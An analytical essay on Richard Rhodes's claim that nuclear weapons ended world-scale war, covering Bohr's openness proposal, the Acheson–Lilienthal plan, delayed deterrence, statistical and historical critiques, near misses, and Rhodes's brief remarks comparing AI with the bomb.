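# Richard Rhodes's nuclear peace thesis as an analogy for AI deterrence

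## Bohr's hope and Rhodes's claim that the bomb ended world-scale war

The nuclear peace thesis is the claim that nuclear weapons are the main reason no world-scale war has happened since 1945. World-scale war means unlimited war between major powers, like the two world wars, and excludes limited and regional wars. Historians call the absence of direct war between the major powers since 1945 the long peace, whatever they think caused it. The American historian Richard Rhodes thinks the bomb caused it. He won a Pulitzer Prize for *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), a history of early nuclear physics and the wartime project to build the bomb, and his later volumes continued the story through the Cold War. Many people who work on artificial intelligence have read the first book for its parallels with their own field, which raises the question of whether advanced AI could put a similar limit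 on war. Rhodes has said only a little about AI.

The thesis rests on deterrence, which means preventing an action by threatening harm that would outweigh the gain. The idea is older than the bomb. In 1940 two refugee physicists in England, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, told the British government that no structure could withstand an atomic bomb, and that the only protection they could think of was to threaten retaliation with a similar bomb. Rhodes retold the episode in *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, a 2023 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel.

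A threat of this kind works only if the country making it can still retaliate after absorbing an enemy's first nuclear attack, an ability called second strike. A country able to destroy its enemy's whole arsenal in one surprise attack would have little to fear, and in a crisis it would have a reason to attack quickly. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, in a 1981 essay excerpted in Understanding Society's *The atomic bomb*, argued that the American and Soviet arsenals had made the balance indestructible, because neither side could destroy enough of the other's missiles to make retaliation bearable.

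### Bohr, 1943 to 1950

Rhodes takes his view of the bomb from the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. Bohr escaped occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, learned in England how far the Allied bomb project had got, and soon afterwards came to Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer's laboratory in New Mexico. In lectures of 1963 and 1964, which The New York Review of Books published in shortened form, Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr's first serious question there was "Is it really big enough?" The question makes sense if Bohr thought, as Rhodes believes, that a big enough weapon would change war itself, while a smaller one would only make bombing cheaper.

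Rhodes calls this idea the complementarity of the bomb. In quantum physics, complementarity was Bohr's word for two descriptions that exclude each other but are both needed for a full account, such as light as a wave and light as a stream of particles. Applied to the bomb, it means that the weapon that threatens civilisation also gives states a reason to end large-scale war. Rhodes attributes the phrase to Bohr, though Oppenheimer remembered Bohr applying the word, in the same context, to love and justice. Rhodes also says that Oppenheimer recruited physicists by promising that their secret work would end this war and might end all war, and he traces the promise to Bohr. But by Rhodes's own account, most of that recruiting took place in late 1942 and early 1943, before Bohr had left Denmark. Either others already shared the hope, or Rhodes has conflated the recruiting promise with Bohr's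 later influence. There is little doubt that Bohr came to hold the hope himself, since he later said, "We are in an entirely new situation that cannot be resolved by war."

This led Bohr to propose openness, or an open world. He knew Russian scientists well, and he expected the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union to break down and an arms race to follow. His remedy was for states to give each other free access to information, so that none could arm in secret. Individuals would keep their privacy, but anything that might threaten the world's security had to be visible to everyone. According to Oppenheimer, Bohr held that no control of atomic energy could work without this openness.

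Bohr also wanted Roosevelt, or someone with Roosevelt's authority, to approach Stalin before a bomb existed. In a memorandum he prepared for Roosevelt in 1944, he reasoned that governments could judge one another's sincerity only once they began discussing what each would concede. In March 1945 he added that if the approach waited until the competition was well advanced, it would look like coercion, and no great nation would give in to that.

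Bohr failed to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill. Felix Frankfurter, a justice of the US Supreme Court, put Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt early in 1944, and the president sent an encouraging message to London. When Bohr met Churchill there, the prime minister and his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, began bickering, and Bohr could hardly speak. Roosevelt received Bohr warmly in late August. But in September he and Churchill met at Hyde Park, his home in New York State, and initialled a note in which they rejected telling the world about the bomb, insisted on the highest secrecy and asked for a close watch on Bohr. Oppenheimer thought they had completely misunderstood the proposal, since Bohr had asked for a private talk with Stalin and had never suggested a public announcement. According to Reardon's summary in *Book review*, Rhodes also faults Oppenheimer for failing to explain Bohr's position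 adequately when American policy-makers met to discuss international control.

Bohr kept trying, and in 1948 he wrote to George Marshall, the US secretary of state, about what it would mean if social conditions in every country were open to comparison. In June 1950 he made his wartime memoranda public in an open letter to the United Nations and again asked for free access to information across borders. The Soviet Union had by then tested its own bomb, and the Korean War began later that month.

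The blog Understanding Society is sceptical that Bohr's scheme would have worked even if someone had listened, because it depended at critical points on voluntary compliance and the incentives to defect were too great. This is a fair objection to Bohr's memoranda, which are vague about what would happen to a country that cheated. Five Americans were the first to work on that problem in detail, in early 1946.

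### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan

In late 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada committed to international control of atomic energy, and the State Department had to work out how to achieve it. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary, appointed a panel of experts under David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Oppenheimer served on it with three men from large companies and gave the others a ten-day course in nuclear physics. Rhodes described their work in a July 2018 lecture in Santa Fe, which the Atomic Photographers Guild published as *Robert Oppenheimer*.

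The panel proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium ore and run the dangerous plants, and that states be forbidden to do this work themselves. It rejected a ban on bombs policed by inspectors because uranium mines and reactors have peaceful uses, so an inspector who found one would still have to work out what the owner intended. Under the panel's plan, any national government that opened a mine would be breaking the rules, and nobody would need to wait for evidence of a weapon. The panel called this a "red light". The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others would have similar plants within their own borders and would not fall behind.

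Rhodes compares the result to a table on which all the guns lie in pieces, within everyone's equal reach. Each country is protected by the time it would take to rearm. As he described it to Patel, if inspectors catch a country that has begun to build bombs, the others try diplomacy, then conventional war, and finally, if necessary, build bombs too. With no bombs in existence at the start, he thinks this might take six months or a year. His spoken version is looser than the document. He has each country running its own nuclear industry under inspection, whereas the panel had given the dangerous stages to an international body because it distrusted inspection alone.

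Accounts of Bohr's reaction differ. Rhodes quotes a letter in which Bohr told Oppenheimer of his "deep pleasure" at the report, but Oppenheimer remembered that Bohr was not happy with it because the panel hadn't made the abolition of secrets central. Both may be true, since Bohr may have left his reservations out of a kind letter to a friend.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly Wall Street financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch complained that the plan had no enforcement. According to Rhodes, he had missed the point, because seizing a plant would be an act of war that everyone would see, and other countries could respond accordingly. Baruch added a promise of swift and sure punishment, demanded that members of the Security Council give up their veto in atomic matters, and insisted that the United States keep its monopoly until everybody else had signed.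 Rhodes says these terms guaranteed a Soviet refusal.

They probably did, but Rhodes concedes elsewhere that the refusal would have come anyway. Stalin would not have renounced the bomb before he knew how to build one, and Rhodes adds that the United States wouldn't have accepted a Soviet monopoly either. He also thinks Oppenheimer was probably right to suspect that Washington was never serious about international control. By Rhodes's own evidence, Baruch spoiled a plan that had almost no chance in 1946. Rhodes is interested in the plan as a design that somebody could still use.

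### How the claim hardened

In the first book, Rhodes is fairly cautious about what the bomb did to war. He credits Bohr, in a passage reproduced in The Nation's *A Colder War*, with foreseeing a "menacing standoff" that would last for decades without formal agreement. Bohr had hoped that statesmen who understood the stalemate in advance might call off the contest before reaching it. Rhodes emphasizes the menace, and he later recalled thinking of the story as the tragic epic of the twentieth century.

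In *Dark Sun* (1995), his history of the hydrogen bomb, Rhodes went beyond describing a stalemate. He wrote that fission had introduced a singularity into human affairs, "a region where the old rules of war no longer applied", which had grown over the decades until it excluded "all but civil wars and limited conventional wars". He goes further in *The Manhattan Project*, a short essay for History News Network, writing that the discovery of how to release nuclear energy has led to a world where "world-scale war is no longer possible". He also suggests that irony may suit the story better than tragedy.

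Rhodes's phrase "no longer possible" fits the rest of his work if it means that a government could no longer choose a world-scale war expecting to come out ahead. He can't mean it quite literally, because he also says repeatedly that such a war could still happen and would destroy the human world.

Rhodes attributes the end of world-scale war to knowledge more than to the weapons themselves. The Frumious Consortium's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb by Richard Rhodes, Pt. 2* (2021) quotes the book's opening pages, where he denies that the scientists made any Faustian bargain. In his view, they had discovered something about how the world works and could not have hidden it from the politicians and generals. If he is right, dismantling every warhead would leave the cause in place.

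Rhodes, in *Richard Rhodes’ 70th Anniversary Speech*, set out the argument in June 2015 under the title "Preserving a Common Past". He gave the opening remarks that month at a Manhattan Project symposium in front of about 300 people, an event recorded in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Video from Manhattan Project Symposium Now Available*; he sat on that foundation's board. With some filling-in from his interviews, the argument goes like this:

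1. War had no natural limit. A state could put all the industry and manpower it had into a war and still hope to exist afterwards, and from the eighteenth century onwards the death tolls climbed almost exponentially.
2. Nuclear energy made unlimited war suicidal. Once more than one power had the bomb, none could fight with everything it had without risking its own destruction.
3. States thereby lost part of their sovereignty. Rhodes counts the ability to make war as the ultimate sovereign power, and nuclear states can no longer use it without restraint, even to defend their borders.
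4. Other ways of settling disputes can grow in that shelter. Since all-out war is closed to them, governments have to find something else.

The first two steps are claims about technology and its effects, and evidence can count for or against them. The third mostly redescribes the second, but adds an irony that Rhodes took up in the foreword to the 25th-anniversary edition. In Milam's (2026) paraphrase in *Book Review*, states claim a right to nuclear weapons to defend their sovereignty, while the weapons endanger everyone, regardless of borders. The fourth step is Bohr's hope, which the first three do not guarantee. They imply only that there may be time for it to be realised.

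Rhodes's evidence is a graph of man-made deaths per year. In the speech, deaths rise above 6 million a year in 1917–18 and peak at 15 million in 1943, a figure that includes the Holocaust. They fall to about 1 million by 1948 and average about that afterward. In his 2023 interviews he put the later level at one to two million, and noted that smoking kills around six million people a year. Deaths began falling from the peak before any bomb existed, as the Second World War wound down, so his case depends on the flat stretch after 1948 and the absence of another spike. "I don't see anything else that explains it as much," he told the podcast host Joseph Walker, in *Richard Rhodes — The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Others think different causes explain it just as much, and Doyle (2015), who worked at Los Alamos for nearly 17 years, published a reply to Rhodes within months of the speech.

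Rhodes also cites wars that nuclear powers gave up without using their bombs, which he told Patel is the best evidence there is. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam when it could have used hydrogen bombs, and Rhodes attributes this to the nuclear powers that backed North Vietnam. He explains the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan in the same way.

### Reykjavik and delayed deterrence

Although Rhodes credits the bomb with ending world-scale war, he wants to get rid of nuclear arsenals. When Walker asked him whether the world had survived so many near misses because nuclear war is hard to start by mistake, Rhodes answered that it was "dumb luck", along with a few officers who risked their careers to stop something already in motion. He counts about 13 occasions in the Cold War that might have ended in a nuclear exchange. He also says that nuclear weapons, like all machines, will eventually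 fail.

Rhodes does not think deterrence explains the size of the arsenals. He calls the formal theory "not a very strong theory", though he grants that the weapons do deter at some basic level. In his account, the arsenals grew because neither superpower knew how many weapons would be enough, Soviet factories had orders to exceed their quotas, and the American armed services had found that nuclear missions brought in money. He says the US Air Force controlled 47 per cent of the defence budget by the early 1950s, after which the navy and the army decided they needed warheads too.

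*Arsenals of Folly* (2007) leads up to the summit at Reykjavik in October 1986, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev nearly agreed to abolish nuclear weapons. As Rhodes tells it, Reagan had wanted this since the end of the Second World War but didn't trust treaties without a backup, which for him was the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield in space against incoming missiles. Gorbachev wanted to escape the cost of the Cold War, and the Politburo had left him free to agree to almost anything so long as the Americans kept the shield in the laboratory. Over two days the two leaders went from discussing medium-range missiles in Europe to discussing the elimination of all nuclear weapons. When Reagan consulted his staff, George Shultz, his secretary of state, told him to take the offer, but Richard Perle, another adviser, warned that Congress would stop paying for the shield. Reagan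 turned the deal down.

Rhodes explains why the Soviets worried enough about a shield nobody knew how to build that it could block an agreement of that size. A leaky shield is useless against a thousand warheads, because those that get through will still destroy the major cities. Against five or ten warheads it might work, and its owner could then attack first and survive the retaliation. Disarmament on its own therefore makes second-strike capability more fragile as arsenals shrink, and the same reasoning applies to a few hidden bombs.

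Delayed deterrence is Rhodes's way around this. Countries would keep the ability to build or deploy nuclear weapons while lengthening the time it would take. At present a missile from Missouri needs about 30 minutes to reach Moscow. In the first stage both sides take the warheads off their missiles and put them in a building beside the silo, with inspectors watching. Next they move the warheads down the road, by 20 miles in the version he gave Walker and 10 in the one he gave Patel, and a launch now takes something like three hours. They go on like this until the warheads are gone and only mothballed factories remain. Rhodes has put the final delay at three months, at six months, and at six months to a year, so the figures are best taken as rough orders of size. (Submarines carry their warheads with them and would need a different procedure.)

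At the end there are no stockpiles, and countries are deterred because everyone knows how to rebuild them. Rhodes calls this "the deterrence of knowledge" in the Santa Fe lecture. The ability to strike back would lie in plants and materials spread across many countries, as the panel proposed in 1946, instead of in submarines and silos.

Patel objected that if a country starts cheating, diplomacy and conventional war take up the months in which it is building its bomb, leaving the countries that waited behind. Rhodes replied that every country would start with the same capability and that each side could watch the other. That helps, but a passage he admires suggests the problem is still hard. In 1952, another panel that Oppenheimer chaired for Acheson wrote that knowledge of the bomb would outlast any system of control, so in a major war one side or the other would probably end up making and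 using atomic bombs. Rhodes reads this as a reason no sensible government would start such a war. But the panel's reasoning also implies that if one did, both sides would race to rebuild, and whoever finished first would have a monopoly for a few weeks against an enemy that had no bombs to strike back with.

The value of a few weeks' lead depends on whether a country can get it unnoticed, which brings the argument back to Bohr's demand for openness. Rhodes accepts that the surveillance his scheme needs did not exist in 1946, but he believes it exists now. He told Patel that international inspectors can account for every warhead outside North Korea. That is mistaken, because the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use and has no power to count the warheads of the nuclear-armed states. Those states would have to open their arsenals to inspection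 before they could safely take the first warhead off its missile.

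## Did nuclear weapons cause the long peace?

Rhodes's scheme, delayed deterrence, would dismantle nuclear weapons but preserve deterrence. It therefore assumes that deterrence is what has stopped the major powers from fighting, which historians and political scientists have debated since the 1980s.

### Gaddis, Mueller and the fifth-floor window

The phrase "long peace" comes from *The Long Peace* (1986) by John Lewis Gaddis, an American historian of the Cold War. Gaddis thought nuclear weapons had made leaders on both sides more cautious than their predecessors, but he also gave other explanations. Two powers dominated the world, which kept alliances simple. They were far apart and hardly depended on each other, so they had little to quarrel over directly. They also came to observe unwritten rules, such as leaving each other's spheres of influence alone. From the 1960s, satellites let each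 side count the other's missiles, which Gaddis thought might matter as much as the bomb. This spying was about as near as the Cold War came to Bohr's open world.

Rhodes has since partly conceded the point about two powers. He told Walker that a pair of rivals is a stable structure, "even mathematically", and that things get unstable very fast once China builds an arsenal to match the other two. If he is right, the Cold War was stable partly because there were only two rivals.

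John Mueller, a political scientist, went much further than Gaddis. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he argued that the United States and the Soviet Union were fairly content with what they had won in 1945, that both remembered the war, and that Soviet leaders expected to gain from revolutions abroad rather than invasions. He added that the United States could outproduce any enemy in a long war. In his view, nuclear weapons made a major war look worse, but it already looked bad enough to avoid. He wrote that a jump from a fiftieth-floor window is more horrible to imagine than one from the fifth floor, but people who enjoy life avoid both. *Bombendämmerung* (2011), a Physics World review of Rhodes's fourth nuclear history, makes the same argument, saying that Soviet doctrine treated a direct war on the capitalist world as stupid, so American weapons had nothing to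 deter.

Robert Jervis, another political scientist, replied to Mueller in the same issue of the journal. A leader who starts a conventional war can hope to win it quickly and with few losses, as German leaders did in 1914 and 1940. That hope is much harder to sustain in a nuclear war, because the losing side can still destroy the winner. This seems right to the extent that leaders will risk a disastrous war if they think they can avoid the disaster. The memory of the First World War did not prevent the Second. Mueller answers that it nearly did, since hardly anyone in Europe except Hitler wanted another war. If so, the peace after 1945 depended on no second Hitler coming to power.

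Some of the decision-makers have said what frightened them. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, told Rhodes that neither he nor President Kennedy would have accepted any decision that led to even one bomb on one American city. By Rhodes's count, the United States had several hundred long-range missiles at the time and the Soviet Union had four. *Arsenals of Folly* (Rhodes, Rosenthal and Myers, 2007), the transcript of a talk at the Carnegie Council in New York, records the exchange. President Eisenhower had once said that the military could use nuclear weapons like a bullet, but by 1956, as Jensen (2021) recounts in an essay for The Montréal Review, he was rejecting his staff's plans for limited nuclear war.

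This is good evidence that the bomb restrained leaders in a crisis, but weaker evidence that they would have fought without it, because the 1962 crisis was about nuclear missiles.

### Doyle's reply and Rhodes's defence

In his June 2015 speech, Rhodes asked whether anyone doubted that the two superpowers would have gone to war if they had not feared nuclear retaliation. Doyle disputed this in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December. He wrote that nuclear weapons and peace between the major powers arrived together, but that this does not show that one caused the other. European integration, alliances, trade, East–West talks and horror at the last war arrived at about the same time. Doyle accepted that the bomb may have played some role, possibly a minor one. He also wrote that longer pauses in major war have happened many times, and cited the political scientists Randolph Siverson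 and Michael Ward, who deny that the postwar peace is historically remarkable.

Doyle's most specific evidence is that Soviet military archives show no intention ever to invade Western Europe or attack the United States. If that is true, Rhodes's rhetorical question is much less persuasive. But the archives date from a time when the United States already had the bomb. The Soviets may have drawn up no such plans because they feared a nuclear response or because they never wanted to attack, so the archives can't separate Doyle's explanation from Rhodes's.

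Doyle also objects to the claim that war had no limits before 1945. He points out that rulers have always declined some wars, as the emperor Tiberius did when he kept Rome out of the fighting beyond its northern frontier. Rhodes could accept this, since his claim concerns what happens once industrial powers start fighting.

When Walker asked in 2023 whether the long peace was a nuclear peace, Rhodes still said he didn't know what else to call it, and pointed to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the superpowers lost without using nuclear weapons. But they had other reasons not to use them there. Guerrillas offer few targets worth a hydrogen bomb, and Jensen argues that leaders also expected a country that used the bomb to become a pariah even if it won. In any case, Rhodes needs to explain why there was no unlimited war, and these cases only show restraint in limited ones.

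Korea is a harder case for Rhodes. In late 1950 China sent its army against American troops, even though the United States had hundreds of atomic bombs and China had none. The two major powers fought for more than two and a half years, so on a strict reading the long peace began only in 1953. Rhodes can reply that the war stayed limited. General Douglas MacArthur proposed dropping a couple of dozen atomic bombs along the Chinese border, and President Truman, who did not want a wider war, eventually dismissed him.

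Walker put a version of Mueller's argument to Rhodes, asking why conventional war isn't deterrent enough if firebombing can burn down a city. Rhodes answered with the history of air power. Giulio Douhet, an Italian officer who had seen the trenches of the First World War, proposed flying over them to bomb the enemy's factories and cities. He expected the population to then overthrow its government and sue for peace. Air forces built their bombers on that theory, but in the Second World War conventional bombing never broke a society by itself.

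That is a fair answer to Walker, but Rhodes complicates his own case with his account of Paul Nitze, later a leading American arms negotiator. Nitze toured Hiroshima and Nagasaki soon after the surrender, thought they looked much like the firebombed cities, and concluded that atomic bombs were not decisive either. If senior officials believed this in the late 1940s, the weapon that made world-scale war unthinkable was probably the hydrogen bomb, which neither superpower had tested before 1952.

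### What the graph of deaths can bear

The dates on Rhodes's graph of man-made deaths raise the same problem. The flat stretch that his case rests on begins in 1948, but the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, so mutual deterrence cannot explain how the flat stretch began. American deterrence alone is not a much better explanation, because Rhodes told Patel that the American arsenal of those years was "a big bluff". During the Berlin blockade of 1948, the United States moved B-29 bombers to England as a warning, but they weren't fitted to carry atomic bombs.

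A further question is what to count. Rhodes's total includes the Holocaust and the deaths from Stalin's forced collectivisation of Soviet farms. By that standard, it should also include the Chinese famine of 1959–61, which followed from Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward. Estimates of the death toll vary widely, but 30 million is common. That averages 10 million a year over three years, two-thirds of the 1943 peak, during the period Rhodes describes as flat.

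Rhodes could leave out the famine because it had nothing to do with war, but he would also have to leave out the deaths from collectivisation. The graph would then show only war deaths, with two large spikes before 1945 and none as high since. The famine undermines any suggestion that the bomb reduced man-made death in general, but it doesn't affect this pattern in war deaths, which is what matters for the nuclear peace thesis.

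Doyle objects that the graph shows only past deaths, so it can't show the risk of a future nuclear war. Such a war could at any moment add a column with hundreds of millions of deaths in hours or days, and perhaps two billion more from famine over the next year or two.

### The statistical studies

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset asked how surprising the quiet since 1945 is. He used data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, about one every two years, to simulate many alternative histories in which the rate of war and the distribution of war sizes stayed constant. The simulations often produced long stretches with few large wars, and equally often produced stretches as violent as 1914 to 1945. Clauset calculated that the present pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically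 significant trend.

Clauset's result does not refute the long peace, though people sometimes take it that way. Very large wars are so rare that even a substantial drop in their frequency would take a century or more to detect. Clauset himself says the result doesn't detract from the proposed causes of the peace. But because of it, Rhodes cannot treat eight decades without a spike as sufficient evidence for his thesis.

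In *Statistical sightings of better angels* (2020), Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård later reached a different answer with nearly the same data. They looked for the year in which the distribution of battle deaths was most likely to have changed, using wars of every size, not only the largest. They found 1950, after which wars tended to be less deadly. That date fits Rhodes's thesis very well because it is one year after the Soviet test, but it could also support Doyle's explanation because it is one year after the founding of NATO and five after the founding of the United Nations.

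In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller measured how often states in a position to fight each other used force, and how deadly their wars became relative to population. Neither declined in the decades after 1945. The one marked drop in the use of force came at the end of the Cold War, when nuclear arsenals were still enormous. This counts against the idea that nuclear weapons made states more peaceful in general, though Rhodes claims only that they prevented the largest wars.

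None of these studies compares countries that have the bomb with countries that don't. Robert Rauchhaus made that comparison in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), using a regression on pairs of states, year by year, from the late nineteenth century to 2000. Pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons were far less likely to go to war but more likely to have clashes short of war. War was more likely when only one state had them.

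In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller noted that earlier work implied two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. An estimate that extreme is a warning sign, because an ordinary regression can push a group's estimated risk arbitrarily close to zero when the group contains almost no wars. Using methods better suited to rare events, Bell and Miller found no significant difference between nuclear pairs and others in either wars or smaller clashes.

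Their result leaves the thesis unproven, but it doesn't show that the bomb has no effect. Nine nuclear states make only 36 pairs, and many of those, such as Britain and France, have no reason to fight. The standard list of wars includes only one between two nuclear states, so any estimate depends heavily on how a method treats that case. More statistics on the same history seem unlikely to settle the matter.

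### Near misses

Rhodes thinks nuclear weapons kept the peace, but he also credits "dumb luck" with preventing them from going off. These claims are more compatible than they may seem, because deterrence works by influencing decisions, and most of the near misses he describes began with a mistake.

In the Carnegie Council talk, Rhodes described a night call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. An officer reported that 200 Soviet warheads were on the way, then called back to say there were 2,000. Brzezinski was about to wake the president when he learned in a third call that someone had loaded a practice tape into the warning computer. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By Rhodes's account, two of the three officers in charge wanted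 to fire and the third refused. In November 1983, a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed Soviet commanders so much that, according to Rhodes, they kept loaded bombers waiting on runways in East Germany. Historians still dispute how close the exercise came to causing a nuclear war.

Jensen supposes that each confrontation carries a 10 per cent chance of nuclear use. After seven confrontations, use at least once is more likely than not, and after fifteen the chance is almost 80 per cent. Jensen thinks 10 per cent is too high, and adds that leaders learn from earlier crises, so the risks aren't independent. But the same calculation can be applied to the 13 or so near misses that Rhodes counts. If each carried a 10 per cent risk, the world had about a one-in-four chance of getting through all of them, and "dumb luck" is the right description. If each carried a 1 per cent risk, the chance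 was 88 per cent, and survival was to be expected.

Nobody knows which figure is closer. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear policy, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that the main problem is having only one history to look at. Even if the risk of nuclear use had been 1 per cent every year, there would have been a 44 per cent chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without any.

### Smaller wars, from Kargil to 2025

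The stability–instability paradox is the idea that safety from nuclear war can make smaller wars between nuclear states more likely, because each side may feel free to fight if it is sure that neither will go nuclear. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir and occupied heights near Kargil. India fought to retake them but kept its forces on its own side of the line. Rhodes told Patel that this was a new and terrifying use of deterrence, as cover for a conventional war, and that Vladimir Putin had copied it in Ukraine. It frightened him partly because he thinks India and Pakistan came very close to a nuclear exchange. The political scientist Glenn Snyder had already described the paradox in 1965.

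The war in Ukraine fits the paradox well in one respect. Russia's nuclear threats helped keep NATO troops out, and NATO's nuclear weapons helped keep Russia from attacking the countries that supplied Ukraine. But Russia's nuclear weapons did not deter Ukraine, a weaker neighbour with no bomb, from invading the Kursk region in August 2024 and holding territory there for months.

India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and launched missile and air strikes, including some on Pakistan's Punjab heartland and, later, on air bases. Pakistan struck back with drones and missiles, and the two sides agreed to a ceasefire after four days. India had refrained from crossing the Line of Control at Kargil, but this time it hit targets deep inside a nuclear-armed state. Its prime minister, Narendra Modi,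 said afterwards that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail".

Those four days can be read as a success for deterrence, because both governments stopped, or as a sign that each crisis starts where the last one ended. There is also less time than there used to be before nuclear weapons could be used. In a 2010 talk on *Twilight of the Bombs*, Rhodes said that both countries kept their weapons in widely separated parts that would take considerable time to reassemble, which is close to his idea of delayed deterrence. India has since developed missiles in sealed canisters that may be able to carry their warheads in peacetime.

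Small wars have become more common. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946, with about 129,000 battle deaths. This death toll is far below the million a year on Rhodes's graph, presumably because his figure also includes deaths from hunger, disease and massacre.

### What a 10 per cent risk would cost

Doyle's missing column can be roughly estimated. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight in January 2026, the closest it has ever been (Salon, 2026), but those seconds can't be converted into a probability. When Patel asked Rhodes about the chance of a nuclear weapon going off in anger within 50 years, Rhodes declined to name a number, then said it was "probably higher than 10%".

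If the chance of nuclear use over 50 years is 10 per cent, and the chance *p* is the same each year, then (1 − *p*)^50 = 0.9 and *p* ≈ 0.0021, or about 0.21 per cent. Rhodes also told Patel that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs could starve up to two billion people, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. If every nuclear use killed that many people, the expected toll would be 0.0021 × 2 billion, or about 4.2 million deaths a year, compared with about one million from ordinary war on his graph.

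Some uses of nuclear weapons, such as a single strike on a ship or an airfield, would not burn a hundred cities or cause such a famine. If only one use in ten did, the expected toll from famine would be 420,000 a year, less than half that of ordinary war.

The two billion figure is itself doubtful. In 2010 Rhodes put the toll of the same war at up to one billion. *Nuclear Famine* (2013) gives two billion in its subtitle as the number of people at risk, not the number who would die. Alan Robock, a climate scientist, and his co-authors wrote in *Scientific American* that a war between India and Pakistan could starve one to two billion people in two years, assuming that stored food had run out, trade had stopped and farmers had not adapted. The South China Morning Post reported this research under the headline *Over 2 billion would die in an India-Pakistan nuclear conflict*, but that figure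 comes from scenarios with more and bigger bombs than Rhodes described. In the underlying paper, published in *Nature Food* (2022), Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues estimate that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs would leave about 255 million people without food after two years.

| Assumption | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Every use kills 2 billion | 4.2 million |
| Every use kills 1 billion | 2.1 million |
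| Every use kills 255 million | 540,000 |
| One use in ten kills 2 billion, the rest few | 420,000 |

Whether the bomb has been worth having depends on how these figures compare with deaths in the world-scale wars it may have prevented. Comparing them with a million deaths from ordinary war shows how large the risk is, but people die in ordinary wars with or without the bomb. Suppose that without nuclear weapons, a war like the Second World War would kill 70 million people every 50 years, an average of 1.4 million a year. On Rhodes's figures, the bomb then kills more people than it saves if more than about one use in three leads to two billion deaths. If it is only half responsible for the long peace, the threshold falls to one in six.

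## What Rhodes said about AI, and what the comparison requires

The AI researchers who admire Rhodes seem to read him mostly for his account of how the bomb was built, and less for his views on how it changed war. *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* follows scientists who saw a dangerous technology coming years before the public did, and people at AI companies recognise themselves in those scientists.

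In May 2023, Patel asked Rhodes whether he knew that his book was a cult classic in AI, and Rhodes said no. Patel explained that AI researchers had recommended it to him. They had noticed that their models got predictably better as they got bigger, and when they extended the curve, they saw something like human-level intelligence a few steps ahead. This reminded them of the early hints of a nuclear chain reaction. Patel said they must picture themselves at about page 400 of the book.

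### Two interviews

Rhodes told Patel there wasn't much question that AI would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy". He noticed that it was terrifying some people while others refused to face it, and he thought people had no idea what was coming. He favoured laws to contain AI, adding that laws on nuclear weapons had had some success.

A few minutes earlier, Rhodes came closer to the nuclear peace thesis. While explaining how the bomb had limited war, he said he kept thinking about Patel's question on AI and could see how it fitted the bomb's story of unintended consequences. The countries that worked on the bomb had hoped for a weapon to surpass all others, like the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, but the bomb limited the power they had expected it to increase.

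Rhodes was describing how the bomb limited national power. He didn't predict that AI would do the same, and he never said what its unintended consequence would be. It could be bad, since in the same answer he called the threat hanging over humanity an unintended consequence of the bomb.

Walker also asked him that year how well the comparison between AI and the bomb held up. Rhodes had thought about AI "a little", and the parallel he found most obvious had nothing to do with physics. It was the moral panic that greets each new medium. People once feared that novels would corrupt young women, and in the 1950s a psychiatrist persuaded Congress that comic books made children violent, which ruined the comics Rhodes had enjoyed as a boy. Television and video games had their turn, and now it was AI's. He expected this reaction to settle down. Further ahead he saw a world "where lies and truths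 are no longer distinguishable", and he had no idea what would happen then. (He had also asked an AI program to write about a nuclear subject in the style of the historian Richard Rhodes, and thought the result "gassy".)

Rhodes compared AI to nuclear energy as a transformative technology, but he also compared the panic over AI to the scare over comic books. The two comparisons are hard to reconcile, though he called the panic only "one level of response". He does not seem to have returned to the subject at length since 2023.

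Rhodes doesn't predict an AI peace in either interview. He told Walker that people said the telegraph would bring world peace, and then said the same of the telephone and the railways, but "it never works that way". His one exception is the bomb, which he says turned out to be too big to use, and he didn't suggest that this is also true of AI.

### What other people have made of the book

Experts and officials regularly compare the arrival of nuclear weapons with the possible arrival of superintelligence, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) recommends the bomb as a case study because little is known about how future technologies will develop, whereas the history of the bomb's development is complete. Most of these comparisons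 concern how people came to build the bomb.

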